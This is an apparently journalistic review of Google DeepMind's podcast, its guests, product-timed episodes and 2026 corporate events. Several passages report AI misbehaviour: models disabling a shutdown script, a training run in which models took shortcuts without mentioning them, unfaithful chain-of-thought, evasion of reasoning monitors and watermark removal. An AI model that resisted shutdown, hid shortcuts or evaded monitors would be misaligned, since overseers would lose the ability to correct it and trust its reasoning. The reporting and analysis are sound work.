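If x is the original list, x̂ the rebuilt one and f the features, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the rebuilding error, the second adds up the strengths of the active features, and λ sets how much the second term counts. In 2024 Nanda's team released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders, one size of which turns 2,304 activations into 16,384 possible features.

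Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature most strongly. If all of it is about bridges, they can guess that the feature represents bridges and test the guess by turning the feature up. When Anthropic turned up a Golden Gate Bridge feature in 2024, its model began mentioning the bridge in almost every response.

Sparse autoencoders have turned out less useful than many people hoped. In 2025 Nanda's team tried them on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, and a linear probe did better. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations from labelled examples. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become a convert to this "really boring technique". By December 2025, reverse-engineering whole models was no longer his team's main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team described a turn towards problems it could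 solve directly and measure.

Auditing is one of those problems. An auditor starts with worrying behaviour, or a suspicion of it, and looks for the cause. In 2025, Nanda and a colleague investigated reports that models sabotaged their own shutdown. While the model worked through a series of maths problems, a message warned that it would soon be switched off, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it saw the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task. When the researchers added an instruction that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. The model had probably been confused about its priorities, and a survival drive wasn't needed to explain what it did.

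That audit had a clear answer, but a clean result can be misleading. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a post in which Nanda was optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". He doesn't expect any current line of research to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Wiblin's summary of their interview gives a more modest target of identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other methods filling the gaps. A model's deception might still fall in the remaining 10%. Nanda would largely agree, which is why he wants a portfolio of methods.

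### Why the written reasoning matters

Ten minutes of the Nanda episode were about a simpler method, reading the model's chain of thought. A model can do only so much calculation in one step. For a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, much as a student uses scrap paper (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A person or another model can read these notes too, and may catch a plan to cheat on a test, for example, before the model acts on it.

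A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued that this reasoning can mislead, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In a 2023 experiment, other researchers gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

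Google DeepMind researchers, including Shah, replied to this kind of objection in 2025. They distinguished reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer from reasoning it needs to reach one. A model can easily leave something out of a justification, but it is harder for it to hide a step it needs. In their tests, models struggled to evade a monitor when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning, unless they had a lot of help. This is a convincing argument for using monitoring to catch complicated plots, but monitoring offers less protection against a simple bad decision, which a model can make without writing out its reasoning.

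Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model does. On 13 October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning could have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts than it was. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

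Shah and Dragan made the general case for monitoring the chain of thought in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform for writing about AGI that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. They described the chain of thought as a way to spot scheming and deception, and wanted developers to preserve it. Dragan had also helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which called the opportunity for such monitoring fragile and acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

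A change in design could make it impossible to monitor a model's reasoning. Hashim discussed a report that OpenAI had built its Astra model in a way that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. If a model does more of its thinking in numbers that never become words, people can read less of it. A company that gives up such a design may fall behind one that doesn't, so goodwill may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish tests of how readable and faithful their models' reasoning is, but the forum is an industry body and its proposal is voluntary. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) takes a firmer position from a legal perspective, arguing that improvements in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

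### Consciousness, uncertainty and watermarks

Murray Shanahan, who advised on the film *Ex Machina*, talked to Fry about consciousness and reasoning in April 2025. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, he and two colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. A chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions may never settle on one. If you regenerate its final answer, it can name a different object that still fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "I'm frightened" may be continuing a story about a frightened machine.

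Some philosophers and scientists object that this doesn't rule out consciousness, since an actor who plays a frightened man is still conscious. They would look for features that are important in theories of consciousness, such as a way of sharing information across the whole system. Shanahan doesn't treat the question as closed either. His argument mostly shows that what a chatbot says about its own consciousness is poor evidence.

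In an August 2026 episode, Zoubin Ghahramani discussed machines that fail to detect their own uncertainty. He has worked for 30 years on the mathematics of uncertainty, much of it Bayesian, which means starting with a probability and revising it as evidence comes in. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It can still be wrong often, provided it reports low confidence in those cases. According to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions after pre-training, but much less so after post-training. So post-training, which is meant to make a chatbot more helpful, may also cause some of its overconfidence. A system that is well calibrated on familiar questions may also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones, where a warning would be most useful.

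The watermarking episode in October 2026 covered SynthID, which puts a hidden signal into AI output. For text, a secret key gives each possible next word a score that looks random. The system slightly favours high-scoring words among those the model might have used anyway. The watermark can't be detected from one word, but over several hundred words a detector with the key can determine that the scores are too high to be due to chance. Google tested this on about 20 million Gemini answers and found no loss of quality in users' ratings.

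Eight minutes of the episode were about SynthID Bio, which marks AI-designed protein sequences without changing what the protein does. Text watermarks are most vulnerable to rewriting. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly natural assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark by making many small changes that preserve quality. SynthID is still useful for identifying output that nobody has tried to disguise, but the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote something.

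### Cyber threats and regulation

Four Flynn's two episodes in October 2025 dealt with determined attackers. Google DeepMind's reading list for them has three items: a threat report, a page on Google's own cybersecurity work, and an introduction to CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and repairs flaws in software. The threat report, published earlier that year, found that state-backed hackers were using Gemini mostly to speed up ordinary work, such as research and fixing code, and had not gained new kinds of attack. That reassuring finding is already dated, because models have since become much better at attacking computer systems. Better models also help defenders, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and many organisations take months to install a repair. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the institute's launch essay listed cybersecurity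 and biological risks among its current concerns.

Nicklas Lundblad, who works on public policy at Google DeepMind, discussed regulation in December 2024, four months after the European Union's AI Act came into force. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can measure this before a model has harmed anyone. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing power, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Testing abilities directly avoids this, but runs into the problem Cotra raised, that nobody fully trusts the tests.

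Lundblad's colleagues have since gone further in public. In an essay republished by the DeepMind Institute, Hassabis proposed testing the most advanced models under a system that could change as the models do. According to Constantin, Legg told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of such models but not pause it was "worth considering". Under the institute's disclaimer, its essays are not Google's official view, so Hassabis's proposal doesn't commit the company.

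## How independent is the podcast, and who hears it?

In its blurb for the podcast, Google DeepMind promises listeners "No hype. No spin, just compelling discussions and grand scientific ambition." In November 2024, the blurb also described the series as "highly-praised and award-winning", which is mild hype. Google DeepMind has since removed that description, but the blurb still includes the promise.

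Apple Podcasts lists Fry as the creator, but Google DeepMind owns the copyright. Emma Yousif, who was DeepMind's content producer on the 2022 season, now both commissions and produces the podcast, so the company has someone on the production team. Its podcast page has no information about who approves the final edit, whether guests can ask for cuts, or what Fry earns. Listeners therefore have to judge the podcast's independence from its choice of guests and subjects, though the missing information doesn't show that anyone has interfered with an episode.

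### Who gets invited

Google DeepMind has named 37 different guests since the podcast came back, counting Neel Nanda, whose surname is missing from the feed. The table groups them by their main employer when their first episode came out.

| Employer | Guests |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 29 |
| Google Labs, which tries out new products | 2 |
| Isomorphic Labs | 2 |
| Waymo | 1 |
| Outside Alphabet | 3 |

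Of the 37 named guests, 34 worked for Alphabet, and two of those, Murray Shanahan and Zoubin Ghahramani, are also university professors. The three outsiders were Paul Nurse, Jennifer Doudna and Fan Hui. Nurse and Doudna shared a stage with Hassabis and Jumper at the AI for Science Forum. Fan, who had advised the AlphaGo team after losing to the program in 2015, appeared for five minutes. None of the three had an episode to themselves. None of the 37 came from a rival laboratory, a regulator or a campaign group.

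The early seasons also relied on DeepMind's staff, but they included more people from outside the company. A 2019 episode on practical uses of AI included Pearse Keane, an eye specialist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Moorfields was DeepMind's partner, so Keane wasn't neutral, but he did treat patients. When Fry returned to AI and eye disease in May 2025, her only guest was Joelle Barral, a research director at DeepMind.

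The recommended reading has narrowed as well. The 2019 episode on ethics directed listeners to ProPublica's investigation of bias in criminal sentencing and to a spoken-word piece by Joy Buolamwini, a prominent critic of facial recognition. For the December 2024 episode on regulation, Google DeepMind recommended Google's AI Principles, a Google blog post about an industry group, and another episode of the podcast. Two months later, Google removed the principles' commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

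### Interviews timed to product launches

Several episodes came out within three weeks of a related Google announcement. Google announced Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024, and the episode with Oriol Vinyals came out the next day. The first cybersecurity episode came three days after the announcement of CodeMender, and the Genie 3 episode came 17 days after Google unveiled the system. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. Kavukcuoglu's episode about Gemini came out on 19 November.

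The show notes for three other episodes from autumn 2026 also point to products. Google DeepMind used the weather episode to advertise WeatherNext 3 as "our most advanced global weather AI model yet", and linked the watermarking episode to a post introducing SynthID Bio. Apart from the usual request for a review, the description of the AlphaGenome 2 episode is just a link to the laboratory's post about the model.

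Independent journalists also time interviews to launches, because that's when companies make people available. But an interview published the day after a launch comes before outsiders have had much chance to test the product. Fry can ask about weaknesses, but often her guest has measured them and she hasn't. The podcast rarely returns to a product a year later with someone who has used it.

Many episodes have no link to a product launch. Shanahan talked about consciousness, and Ghahramani discussed three decades of research on uncertainty. The company probably has the least to gain from a particular answer in these episodes.

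### The awkward events of 2026

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 580 employees worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance later signed an open letter asking Google to reconsider. OpenAI, Microsoft and others had signed similar agreements, while Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on both uses.

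In May, London staff began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the laboratory's AI safety team, resigned in June, citing the Pentagon deal as the trigger. Google had also promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July, and hadn't released it by 10 August.

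On 5 August, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory as a senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Hassabis said the change was his own decision and would give him time for the big picture. Three engineers told Nolan that it moved power from London to California, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson denied that and said the laboratory would keep its own leadership and its research freedom.

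The podcast released no episodes between 10 March and 23 June, a period that included the Pentagon deal and the start of the union campaign. Eight episodes have come out since. The military contract, the union, the delayed model and the change in leadership don't appear in their descriptions or published chapter lists. A guest may have mentioned one of these in passing, since a few lines of description leave out most of a 45-minute conversation, but probably none was a main subject.

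Omitting the Pentagon contract is forgivable in most of the eight episodes, such as Peter Battaglia's on hurricanes. It is harder to excuse in Nanda's interview, because he works on safety and the interview came out the month after Turner resigned. All the chapters after the introduction are about research. The producers could have found a critic inside the company. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the laboratory, had publicly dismissed the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words".

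The November interview with Kavukcuoglu is the hardest to excuse, because he now runs the laboratory. He and Fry last spoke on the podcast in 2019, when he was director of research and showed her round the headquarters. Google DeepMind's description of the new episode emphasises how the laboratory has changed in the seven years since, from producing specialised systems such as AlphaGo to building general ones. It does not mention the previous three months, in which Kavukcuoglu had taken over from the podcast's most frequent guest.

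Other interviewers started from Kavukcuoglu's new job. The Information put it in the title of its interview, *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. Jessica Lessin, the publication's founder and editor-in-chief, asked him at an event in San Francisco how Google was carrying out its AI strategy and when autonomous systems would arrive. The strategy question concerned the company's performance, the sensitive subject that summer. Google's own Gemini podcast billed its interview with him as partly about coding agents, an area where a company spokesperson had admitted to Nolan that Google needed to improve.

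Fry's interview covered recursive self-improvement ten days before the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu discussed it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu considered it a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faisal added that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs without people. So the podcast does take on difficult questions about where AI is going, but it seems much less likely to raise them about its owner.

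Nolan's reporting also shows what interviews with executives tend to miss. One engineer traced the delays to the summer of 2025, when Google focused on search and chat and gave coding too little priority. Months later, in the December episode, Hassabis promoted Gemini 3, which led its rivals at the time. By August 2026 the head of an independent benchmarking company ranked Google's strongest released model behind several competitors' models. A chief executive filmed by his own company has good reasons not to describe a mistake while it's still happening. Anonymous engineers can do so, though they may have grudges, and Google disputed parts of their story.

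### The guests who left

At least five of the 37 guests no longer work for Alphabet. Raiza Martin left within weeks of her NotebookLM episode to start a company, and David Silver left in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence. John Jumper joined Anthropic in June, seven months after his episode on AlphaFold. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Jeff Dean and Vinyals were leaving together to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that Google will invest in.

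What these guests told Fry about subjects such as AlphaFold is no less true now that they have left, but their departures matter for opinions about the company, because people can be franker once they have gone. Dean told *The New York Times* that his new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interests, and indicated that this gave him more freedom than he had at Google. It would have been surprising for Google's chief scientist to bring this up on Google's podcast. New listeners can still hear his episode, which introduces him under his old title and includes his views on Gemini's long-term potential.

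### How hard does Fry press?

The podcast has real strengths. Hassabis has appeared three times since August 2024, and few interviewers get that much time with the head of a leading laboratory. Fry is a mathematician, so her guests can get past the basics quickly, and she notices gaps in their answers. Her heart-rate objection to Silver summed up a serious AI safety problem in one sentence, and she got Hassabis to concede that the problem of Gemini making things up was only about half fixed.

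She is good at these challenges, which are about how the technology works, but she can be less guarded about larger claims. She opened the Shane Legg episode with "AGI is coming. That's what everyone seems to be saying," which leaves open whether everyone is right. But in Google DeepMind's transcript, she closes by saying herself that people are bad at understanding exponential growth, and that "AGI is not a distant thought experiment anymore". Legg's forecast for 2028 is striking, but he works for a company that is trying to build AGI. A documentary could have followed his interview with a sceptic's response.

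The final episode of 2025 had a similar moment. Fry said she wanted to look beyond headlines and product launches. According to Google DeepMind's transcript, when she asked Hassabis what had changed most in the past year, he almost immediately brought up a product launch, the release of Gemini 3, though that was a fair answer to her question.

A second voice would help most on regulation. In notes on the August 2024 interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that Hassabis argued for rules that are easy to adapt. He said rules written five years earlier would have been aimed at something completely different from generative AI. He would begin by strengthening existing regulation in areas such as health and transport. His position is reasonable, but it also suits a company that would rather not have a strict new law. Hassabis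 is unlikely to make that second point himself, so listeners need to hear it from someone else.

Fry's television work gives her more distance from her subject. TV Guide's *The Future with Hannah Fry* lists a six-part series on BBC Two, including an episode called "Weaponising Data" about the death of privacy and its possible risks and benefits. The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) reviewed the programme under a headline about whether AI could put humans in zoos, as humans did with gorillas. The comparison is well known in AI safety. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their future depends on what a more intelligent species decides.

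The newspaper chose that headline, so it isn't a perfect guide to Fry's tone. The podcast has covered the same fear in Anca Dragan's episode about preventing threats to humanity's survival. But that episode was titled *AI Safety...Ok Doomer*, a joke at the expense of people who worry about AI, and Dragan, who answered the questions, was in charge of safety at the company. The Irish Times said Fry was on "much firmer ground" with machine learning than she had been on *Celebrity Traitors*, where she apparently did very badly.

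### Audience and awards

The podcast has a respectable audience for a science programme, as far as the charts can show. It ranked between 28th and 49th on Spotify's British science chart from 25 March to 4 April 2026, and between 33rd and 70th on Apple's from 7 to 16 June. Both periods fell in the long gap between episodes, so people were finding the back catalogue. As you'd expect during a gap, the podcast fell about 20 places on Spotify by the end of the period. Chart positions are relative, so they don't show how many people listen.

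By October 2025, ten months after release, Google DeepMind's episode *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* had 36,532 views on YouTube, on a channel with 663,000 subscribers. That is about one view for every 18 subscribers, which is modest for a launch-week interview with one of Gemini's leaders. The count excludes everyone who listened on an audio app, and one episode is a poor guide to the rest.

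The podcast also influences people who never listen to it. The Decoder ran a news story on Hassabis's remark to Fry that AI was overhyped in the short term, and readers who follow AI policy got his views on regulation from the forum notes. Readers of either see what he said without Fry's questions.

The Lovie Awards recognised the series in 2022 and the Webby Awards in 2023, both for the old documentary format. The podcast's Apple listing still read "award-nominated" in April 2024, but had changed to "award-winning" by that November, three months into the new run.
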